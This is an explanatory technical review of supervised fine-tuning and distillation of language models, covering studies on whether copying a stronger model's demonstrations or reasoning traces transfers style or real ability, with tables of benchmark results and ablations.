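# Supervised fine-tuning on narrow demonstrations: when models copy style instead of gaining ability

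## What is supervised fine-tuning, and what does it mean to learn only the style?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model after its main training. Developers collect example outputs, called demonstrations, and train the model to be more likely to produce them. A demonstration can be a short answer, a worked solution to a mathematics problem, or a record of someone ordering groceries in a web browser. SFT is a common step in building a usable model, and it often raises test scores substantially. It is less clear whether higher scores reflect new ability, because a model can learn to write like its demonstrations without being able to do what their writer did.

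Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a user who asks a base model for the capital of France and gets back a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions usually appear in lists.

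### The training objective

SFT keeps the prediction task and changes the text. Training lowers a number, the loss, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define as an average over all the demonstrations. For a single demonstration it comes to

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

- $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the demonstrated output, which is $n$ tokens long.
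- $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the demonstration, and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the demonstrated tokens before it.
- $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token, once it has the prompt and the earlier tokens. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written $\theta$.

The logarithm turns a probability near 1 into a penalty near zero and a small probability into a large penalty. Suppose the demonstrated reply about France is "The capital is Paris", counted as four tokens. The base model is more likely to continue with another quiz question, so it gives "The" a probability of only 0.05, then gives the remaining three tokens 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The penalties are 3.00, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.11, which total about 3.4. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the total drops to about 0.5. The model now answers the question, but all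 of the improvement came from the first token, which contains no geographical information. This uneven spread of loss across tokens is one proposed reason why style transfers so easily.

For reasoning tasks, the demonstrated output consists of a reasoning trace $r$ (the written steps between question and answer) and the final answer $a$. The formula adds up penalties token by token, and no term depends on whether $r$ supports $a$, so it does not guarantee that a model learns the causal structure of a solution. Yu and colleagues write in their survey that fitting long traces forces a model to learn this structure, but they also cite experiments on both sides of the question.

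### Teachers, students and the source of the text

The teacher is the person or model that produced the demonstrations, and the student is the model being trained. When the teacher is a model, SFT is a form of distillation. In full distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the SFT loss from full distillation by replacing the teacher's full set of probabilities with the one token the teacher sampled, which gives the formula above. Training on sampled tokens is often the only option, because providers of the strongest commercial models release text but keep the probabilities private.

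Robotics has an older name for the same idea, behaviour cloning, which means learning to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, which makes next-token prediction behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss. The known weakness of behaviour cloning is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the learner into a situation that no demonstration covered, where the next mistake is more likely. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road. It is debatable whether language models must have this problem. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* attributes it to imperfect learning (through the data, the architecture or the optimisation) and finds no fundamental limit in next-token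 prediction itself.

A model that chooses tokens or actions is also called a policy. On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained, and text from any other source is off-policy. SFT on a teacher's outputs is therefore off-policy. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) trained a small Llama student both ways, and the two conditions differed only in which model wrote the training text.

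SFT is usually compared with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own attempts, a reward scores them, for example by whether the final answer is correct, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. RL needs only a way to score attempts, not the demonstrations that SFT requires.

Demonstrations for agents, models that act through tools, are longer. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and the observations it received. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) trains web agents that write five things at every step: free-form thoughts, a running plan, the number of the current plan step, a note to memory and one browser command. Only the command acts on the web page. The other four parts influence the agent's later steps, and the SFT loss counts their tokens the same way it counts the command's.

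### Style, ability and three ways to confuse them

Style means the wording, layout, length and typical moves of an output, all of which a model can reproduce without solving the task. Ability means getting the task right on new problems, including problems that differ from the training examples in wording, format or difficulty. Learning style can be useful. Verma's search agent, for example, needed a round of SFT before its attempts were well-formed enough to grade during RL. The problem is when a model learns style without gaining ability, which can happen in several ways.

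An agent can copy the style of the trajectories it is trained on. Verma's team fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert records in which a person searched, found the results inadequate, searched again with a better query and then answered. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

A student can also copy a rationale (the reasons a demonstration gives for its answer or action) that it cannot use. Suppose a teacher's proof begins "by symmetry, let $a$ be the largest" and later relies on that ordering. The student opens its own proof with the same sentence, even though $a$ and $b$ play different roles in its problem. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this risk as greatest for smaller models, when expert traces impose a form of reasoning that the model can hardly reproduce. Ishmam and Marino measured a related mismatch using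 perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. When a stronger model corrected a student's failed steps, the corrections had several times the perplexity of the student's own text, and the gap was far wider in the reasoning than in the actions. High perplexity shows that the text is unlike what the student would write, but it doesn't show that the student cannot learn from it.

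Finally, training can strengthen a superficial pattern that accompanies correct outputs in the training data but does not make them correct. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trace such patterns to biases, quirks in how a dataset was built, and other "shortcut" features. For example, the word "tangent" often appears near a right angle in geometry exercises. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models called the wrong angle in a tangent diagram 90 degrees. The models already relied on the keyword before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on ordinary problems with solutions made the error worse. In a companion test, the phrase "right angle" made models more likely to apply the Pythagorean theorem to triangles whose stated angle was not 90 degrees.

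### Four outcomes behind one score

When a benchmark score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have gained a new ability. The training may also have brought out an ability the base model already had, which researchers call elicitation. Or the model may only have begun to put its answers where the scoring program looks for them, or may have memorised the benchmark's answers.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate elicitation from new ability using accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts and computation. The budget matters because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so almost any behaviour is possible with unlimited attempts. If a base model solves a problem in 2 attempts out of 100 and the trained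 model in 80, training has elicited the solution, but if no realistic number of attempts would have produced it before, training has created a new ability. Li and Liu stress that knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or RL is not enough to tell which occurred. Demonstrations from a stronger model or a search procedure can teach a model behaviours it could not practically produce before, while RL that stays close to the base model mostly changes how likely existing behaviours are. Verma's RL runs fit the second description, since accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Li and Liu admit that the definition is imprecise, because the support grows with the budget and no single estimator determines it.

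Scores taken before training also cannot establish whether fine-tuning added a new ability, because a model can score zero whether the ability is hidden or absent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* and propose measuring how much usable information training puts into the model. They add up the loss on each training example when the model first sees it, then subtract the loss that the finished model would incur on the same number of fresh examples. Their toy models also suggest that models learn format early in training, because it is simple, and ability later, so a steep first improvement is weak evidence of ability.

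The strongest version of the elicitation view is the superficial alignment hypothesis (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that nobody had defined those terms. They instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when the program can use the model's weights. For some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. However, models with only pretraining could need programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and later training cut that length by orders of magnitude. On this measure, later training makes it much easier to reach performance that pretraining has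 already made possible.

Format compliance can have a large effect on scores. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a base model scored 0 out of 200 largely because it did not end its replies with the required "ANSWER:" line; spot checks found correct reasoning. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored one set of stored outputs twice. On a science quiz, the gain from training was 30.6 points when the scoring program read only answers inside a LaTeX box, but 9.8 points when it also accepted answers in plain text. These models were trained with RL, so the problem is not limited to SFT. For a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain came from format.

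In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on ten worked solutions, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 54.2 to 81.2. Ten solutions with wrong answers still raised it to 79.2. The researchers attribute the gain to format, meaning step-by-step working. The boxed final answer alone cannot explain the rise, because training on ten examples that contained only a boxed answer lowered the score to 16.8. The word "format" can be misleading here, because getting a model to write out steps it could already carry out is better described as elicitation.

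Familiarity with a type of test can also be mistaken for ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models and found that the fine-tuned models scored 27 points higher on average. This advantage almost vanished once RL had made the models familiar with the task before testing. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained by SFT on a strong reasoning model's traces, kept a consistent lead, which is evidence against attributing every gain from SFT to familiarity.

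Memorised answers show a different pattern. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per question from a model trained on part of a test. The model's answers followed one fixed path on the leaked questions but many different paths on the others.

### Two models with the same score

Two invented models take a test of ten shopping questions, all in the form of the first row below. Model A works out what the question asks. Model B multiplies the two numbers if the word "each" appears and adds them otherwise.

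| Question | Right answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens cost 3 dollars each. What do 4 pens cost? | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One pen costs 3 dollars. What do 4 pens cost? | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 friends share 12 pens so that each gets the same number. How many does each get? | 3 | 3 | 48 |

Both models get nine of the ten questions right, missing only the hard multiplication, 47 times 86. If we reword all ten questions as in the second row, model A still gets nine right, but model B gets none. Model B also fails in the third row, which keeps the keyword but changes the problem. A model that had only memorized the ten answers would fail as soon as the price changed from 3 dollars to 5, whereas model B can handle that change.

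In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on carefully checked paraphrases. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A single flipped answer is therefore poor evidence of copying. A large drop across a whole set of questions is stronger evidence, particularly when there is an independent reason to suspect copying. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports such a case. When 100 exam questions were indirectly reworded, accuracy across six models fell most in law and ethics, subjects whose questions had high contamination rates.

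### What "narrow" can mean

Demonstrations can be narrow because there are few of them or because they come from a single domain. A small number of examples does not by itself prove that learning was shallow, since the survey by Yu and colleagues cites several studies in which fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples substantially improved reasoning. On single-domain training, the survey cites work in which SFT on mathematics lowered performance on general tasks.

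The demonstrations may all come from one teacher model, and the student then learns that teacher's patterns. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes traces from DeepSeek-R1 that keep branching into new ideas without following any of them far, and students that learn to do the same.

Demonstrations may also be narrow because they all share one format. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) trained models on a box-pushing puzzle and a card game. Early in training, the models followed altered instructions, but they rapidly stopped doing so as training continued. The paper hypothesizes that a single unchanging prompt template teaches a brittle mapping from surface tokens to actions.

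The last kind of narrowness is a poor match between the data and the student. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that SFT is efficient when demonstrations stay close to situations the student reaches on its own, and brittle when they cover a narrow range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma student than in a smaller Qwen3 student, which the paper attributes to the poorer match. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Gemma student had already been instruction-tuned, while the Qwen3 student was a base model.

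## Do models that copy a stronger model's answers gain its abilities?

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned freely available models on the outputs of OpenAI's commercial models and reported near parity. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If these claims were right, anyone with paid access to a strong model could cheaply copy its abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this and found that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge or problem-solving ability.

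The researchers trained three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly from conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then judged answers to 255 new prompts. They compared an answer from ChatGPT with one from an imitation model, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. The workers rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

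The models were also tested automatically on exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), factual questions about Wikipedia topics (Natural Questions), programming tasks (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K). On all four, however, training on the general conversations left accuracy flat or lowered it, and adding more conversations did not help. Accuracy did improve steadily with larger base models. The researchers argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a training set perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data could not make up the difference.

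Some of the decline may be due to format. The researchers suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks, and Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, which penalises chatty replies. Format is a less convincing explanation for the lack of improvement on MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option.

### Why the raters missed the errors

One prompt was a question about how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, another RL method. REINFORCE adjusts a model using the total reward from each attempt, which varies a lot by chance. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, and comparing the actual reward with that estimate makes training less noisy. ChatGPT's answer explained this mostly correctly. The imitation model's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a numbered list of differences and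 a summary, but its content was wrong. For example, it claimed that standard REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action", but standard REINFORCE has no critic. A reader who doesn't already know the algorithms couldn't easily notice such errors.

Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the models matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA also used a list only 13% of the time. The model trained on 150 million tokens used one 81% of the time, nearly as often as ChatGPT itself did when it answered the same prompt again (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the original model to 98% for the trained one, the same as ChatGPT's.

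Crowd workers without specialist knowledge, or without much time to check facts, tended to reward these qualities. The researchers also left programming prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so it did not cover one of the areas where the automatic tests found no progress. Replacing people with a model doesn't remove the problem, because using GPT-4 as the judge produced the same trends, although it favoured ChatGPT somewhat more.

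Copying style did have some value. The imitation models followed instructions much better than their base models. They also produced less toxic text, because they had learned from ChatGPT's answers to decline certain requests.

### Copying one task or copying everything

The paper distinguishes broad imitation, which aims to reproduce a teacher model's behaviour across all kinds of requests, from local imitation, which aims to do so for a single task. For local imitation, the researchers had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 examples resembling Natural Questions and separately collected its summaries of 200,000 passages. The results considerably limit the paper's pessimistic conclusion.

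| Model and training data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no imitation | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, broad imitation | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, local imitation | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B, no imitation | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B, broad imitation | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, local imitation | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Training on the 6,000 targeted examples closed about two thirds of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter base model and ChatGPT on factual questions, while training on the much larger general collection widened it. Six thousand questions and answers are unlikely to have contained most of the facts in the test, so much of the gain probably came from training the model to state briefly facts it had already learned, which would make it elicitation. This fits the researchers' view of fine-tuning as a light way to get a model to use its existing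 knowledge. They also warn that if the teacher's answers contain facts the student lacks, training may teach the student to guess.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a similar but more optimistic view of fine-tuning, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, alignment (here, the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

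The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples with varied prompts and answers in one consistent style. In 43% of comparisons on 300 test prompts, human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers then added 30 example conversations to the training data and graded the model's replies in ten test chats. The share they graded excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations could hardly teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so this is good evidence that the training elicited an ability the model already had.

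*LIMA* is much weaker evidence about reasoning or factual accuracy, because it relied mainly on ratings of open-ended answers, the same kind of measurement that had made the ChatGPT copies look so good. Crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time, but a shared bias toward confident prose could also produce that agreement.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction following and "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts. Accuracy followed a power law,

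$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of training examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to the results. If $b$ were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The pattern must break down eventually, since accuracy cannot pass 100%, but the models kept improving well beyond the small number of examples that the hypothesis suggests should be enough.

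The most direct comparison used 1,000 training examples in each condition. A Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems after training on the *LIMA* examples and 46.5% after training on GSM8K examples. When GPT-4o compared their GSM8K answers using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, it preferred the *LIMA*-trained model 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o's ratings matched accuracy better on multihop questions, where it preferred the more accurate model 57% of the time and the less accurate one 20% of the time.

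Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 training examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training set. This supports the hypothesis's claim that models learn format quickly, but weakens its claim that they have little left to learn afterwards.

The team also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, using 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. They compared the base model with a version already trained to answer multihop questions about older facts. After further training on the events, the base model's score on multihop questions about them rose from 12% to 37%, and the previously trained version's rose from 27% to 55%. The researchers conclude that reasoning practice helps a model absorb new facts, but the gains of 25 and 28 points are nearly the same,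 which weakens that conclusion. There is better evidence that practice helps a model use facts supplied in the prompt, where the base model gained 22 points and the previously trained version gained 44.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who measure how short a program can adapt a model to a task, argue that the critics tested a stronger claim than the hypothesis requires. In their version, a little information must be enough for high performance, but not necessarily for the best possible performance. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought a base model with 32 billion parameters to 72.2% on GSM8K. A program the size of one image file brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that, which they take to suggest that reaching the limit may require far more information. This is compatible with the power law, since the first large gain takes little information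 and later gains take much more.

The answer also depends on what counts as superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies never measured how much of alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say the paper defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone, and that mathematical reasoning requires more than such changes. They reply that knowledge can be easy to bring out even when changing one layer is not enough.

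### Reasoning traces gave much larger gains

The experiments on ChatGPT imitation used ordinary chatbot answers. By 2025, developers could also copy reasoning models, which write long reasoning traces before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes smaller Qwen and Llama models that the company DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model, without RL on the students. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL without a teacher. The student also scored higher on graduate-level science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and programming (57.2% against 40.2%). These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that copied text transfers only style.

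The gains did not require 800,000 samples. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on one DeepSeek-R1 solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, including the roughly 15% of solutions that were wrong. They compared the result with three public models that other groups had trained from the same base with RL alone.

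| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Training problems | AIME 2024 | HMMT February 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 16.8 | 1.9 | 34.9 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1 traces | 920 | 61.2 | 34.6 | 60.0 |
| RL alone (DAPO) | 17,000 | 50.6 | 13.8 | 48.7 |
| RL alone (ORZ) | 57,000 | 41.9 | 20.9 | 57.7 |
| RL alone (SimpleRL) | 8,000 | 27.3 | 5.4 | 48.4 |

HMMT is another mathematics competition, held after both the base model and the teacher were released, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gain there. GPQA Diamond tests biology, physics and chemistry, so training only on competition mathematics also helped in other subjects. However, the numbers of problems are not a fair measure of the resources used, because each of the 920 came with a full solution from a much stronger model.

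The student did copy DeepSeek-R1's style. It often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which the RL models almost never did. It also averaged about 14,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 1,100 for the base model. Longer working gives a model more chances to find and correct mistakes, but length does not fully explain the ranking, because the ORZ model wrote more than the DAPO model on these problems and scored lower.

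To test whether the wording itself mattered, Hu and colleagues blocked the student from producing its characteristic words. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, still about level with the best RL model, so the student had evidently learned more than a set of words. However, the test cannot show how much the underlying behaviour contributes, because the student sometimes switched to Chinese and expressed the same doubts there. The version published the following year, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), attributes the gains to flexible reasoning, meaning that the model tries several approaches and monitors its own progress. The evidence for this is mostly a positive correlation between how often models did these things and how well they scored.

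Distillation does not always beat RL. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the DAPO model averaged 93.6% on three easier mathematics benchmarks, while a DeepSeek-R1 student built on the same base averaged 91.4%. But differences in testing can easily change scores by more than that. On MATH-500, one of the three benchmarks, the DAPO model scored 91.6% in this paper but only 68.0% in tests by Hu and colleagues. They suspect that the model had learned to give whole-number answers because its RL training rewarded only those.

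### Did the students gain new abilities?

A higher score on the first attempt could still be elicitation, so another test is to give each model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts, known as pass@$k$, is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts adds almost nothing to its single-attempt accuracy, but with 256 attempts the chance of at least one success is 92%. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained model as the number of attempts, $k$, grows.

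*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 student. The student clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. The paper also found that RL alone did not extend what the base model could already do, but researchers still disagree about this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites other work in which longer, carefully controlled RL did extend what a model could solve.

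Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, studied what student models gain, using a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. They had it attempt 7,500 training problems 256 times each, discarded the problems it never solved, and trained it on a stronger model's correct solutions to the rest. This was meant to teach the stronger model's way of reasoning without teaching any new mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up as the number of attempts increased. The trained model never solved seven of the 18 test problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts.

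By contrast, DeepSeek's own student of the same size solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts per problem. The base model solved 56.7% and made no further progress when the researchers doubled its attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that copying reasoning patterns improves accuracy, but that only new knowledge extends what a model can solve. The first conclusion is well supported for this small model. The second is less certain, because DeepSeek's student had a different teacher and 800,000 training samples, while Kim and colleagues' student had at most 30,000, and either difference could have contributed to the result.

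In the same study, training the base model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy by only 0.8 points. Training it on solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model raised accuracy by 11.6 points, almost to the RL model's level. SFT could therefore pass on most of RL's gain once RL had produced better demonstrations. By contrast, *Hint Tuning* (2026), whose students include models already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, found that a student's own traces worked better than DeepSeek-R1's. A student that already reasons at length may learn less from a teacher's examples, and training on an unfamiliar style may harm it more.

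### Why the 2023 result is not a general law

The later students differed from the ChatGPT copies in several ways. Many started from stronger base models, which Gudibande and colleagues had identified as the most effective improvement. Training on the 920 AIME solutions was also closer to local imitation, which had worked in 2023, than to broad imitation. The tests were different too. A long trace can help a model work out a mathematical answer, but it can't supply a missing fact about a Wikipedia topic.

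The demonstrations also contained more information, because a trace gives the student intermediate steps that a finished answer mostly leaves out. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested the effect of this with a student trained to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of the test tasks when the demonstrations included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% when they didn't. The student kept most of its performance without the reasoning, so in this case the recorded actions alone taught it a good deal.

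## What does a model learn from copied reasoning: wording, structure or content?

A student model can copy a reasoning trace's characteristic words, its calculations, and the order that makes later steps depend on earlier ones. Hu and colleagues' student copied DeepSeek-R1's characteristic words, but that does not show which property of the traces raised its scores. To find out, researchers damage one property of the training traces, fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on them, and compare it with a copy that was not fine-tuned and a copy trained on intact traces. If the score hardly falls, the student did not need that property.

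Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. Before this training, the student followed instructions but did not write long traces. Each demonstration was a block of thoughts followed by a tidy worked solution.

To test wording, the researchers used a language model to find sentences with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and removed them. To test content, they replaced digits with random ones, or trained on an equal number of traces that had reached wrong answers. To test structure, they split the reasoning into steps at each backtrack, check or change of direction, then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, leaving the worked solution unchanged.

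| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 54.2 (printed as 56.7) |
| Intact | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| All reflective sentences removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
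| 67% of steps deleted | 84.2 | 26.7 | 53.5 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced from other problems | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

The other two tests, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, both use competition mathematics problems. Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7 for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2. Measured against 54.2, the student trained on shuffled traces improved slightly instead of getting slightly worse.

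Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. Some of the differences behind this conclusion are too small to interpret. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, yet the test makes up a quarter of the average. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that the student lost with wrong answers. If a model had a 40% chance on each of 30 problems, the standard deviation of its score from luck alone would be

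$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.089,$$

or about 9 points. The keyword results also jump around: removing 20% of the reflective sentences gave an average of 62.3, removing half gave 65.9, and removing all of them gave 63.0. The loss from shuffling is more secure, because MATH-500 is a much larger test and the student solved 37 fewer of its problems than the student trained on intact traces.

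### Reflective words and longer answers

The student kept most of its gain without seeing reflective sentences in training. Using reflective words was also not enough to produce the gain. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used these words 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much as before training, but its average score was no better.

Hu and colleagues blocked their student's characteristic words after training, and its AIME 2024 score fell by about 11 points. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' result, but Hu and colleagues' student had already learned to begin its checks with those words, whereas Li and colleagues' student could learn to check its work without them.

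Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to produce the style of reasoning traces artificially. They examined 17,000 successful traces and found four recurring stages: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and drawing the results together. Phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "what if" marked the transitions between stages. They described this pattern in a prompt and had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, write traces that followed it. They then trained three student models on about 18,000 of these traces, and trained other copies of the same models on an equal number of DeepSeek-R1 traces. The table gives MATH-500 scores.

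| Training text | Llama 3.2, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o traces written to the template | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| Template traces with wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |

The template traces worked nearly as well as real ones for the two smaller students. On AIME 2024, the teacher, GPT-4o, solved 16.7% of the problems when it used the template itself, while the Ministral student solved 33.3% and the Qwen student 46.7%. Even allowing for the small test, these two students probably had some of that ability before training. The traces likely taught them to work at length and so to use more of what they already knew.

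However, the experiment does not isolate style. Lippmann and Yang gave GPT-4o up to five tries at each problem and kept only traces with correct answers, so the students also saw thousands of sound solutions. Even the versions with wrong answers contained correct reasoning up to the answer. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that style alone improves reasoning. The experiment had no comparison with ordinary step-by-step solutions from GPT-4o, filtered in the same way but written without the template, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the pauses and second thoughts and how much from seeing correct working in any style.

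*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes defending against copying by steering a teacher to write in styles meant to make its traces poor training material. One style uses dense technical jargon. In another, the teacher commits to a wrong answer, retracts it and starts again. Li and colleagues found that traces need to show errors and recoveries, which gives some reason to doubt that this second style would always work.

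A student can also learn to write longer answers without learning when they are useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for teacher models but collapsed in students trained by SFT, which, according to the paper, copied only the length. Li and colleagues' student did adjust its length somewhat, averaging about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,000 on the much harder AIME problems. The two findings are compatible because a student can write more on a harder test and still misjudge how much reasoning individual problems need.

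### Wrong answers and random numbers

Sorting reasoning traces by their final answers only roughly separates good reasoning from bad, since one slip in a long, otherwise sound trace can lead to a wrong answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) inspected small samples of traces written by a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. Six of ten wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of ten right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. One problem asked how many four-course programmes a student could choose from six courses, if the programme had to include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model reached the correct answer, 9, by counting the same three programmes three times.

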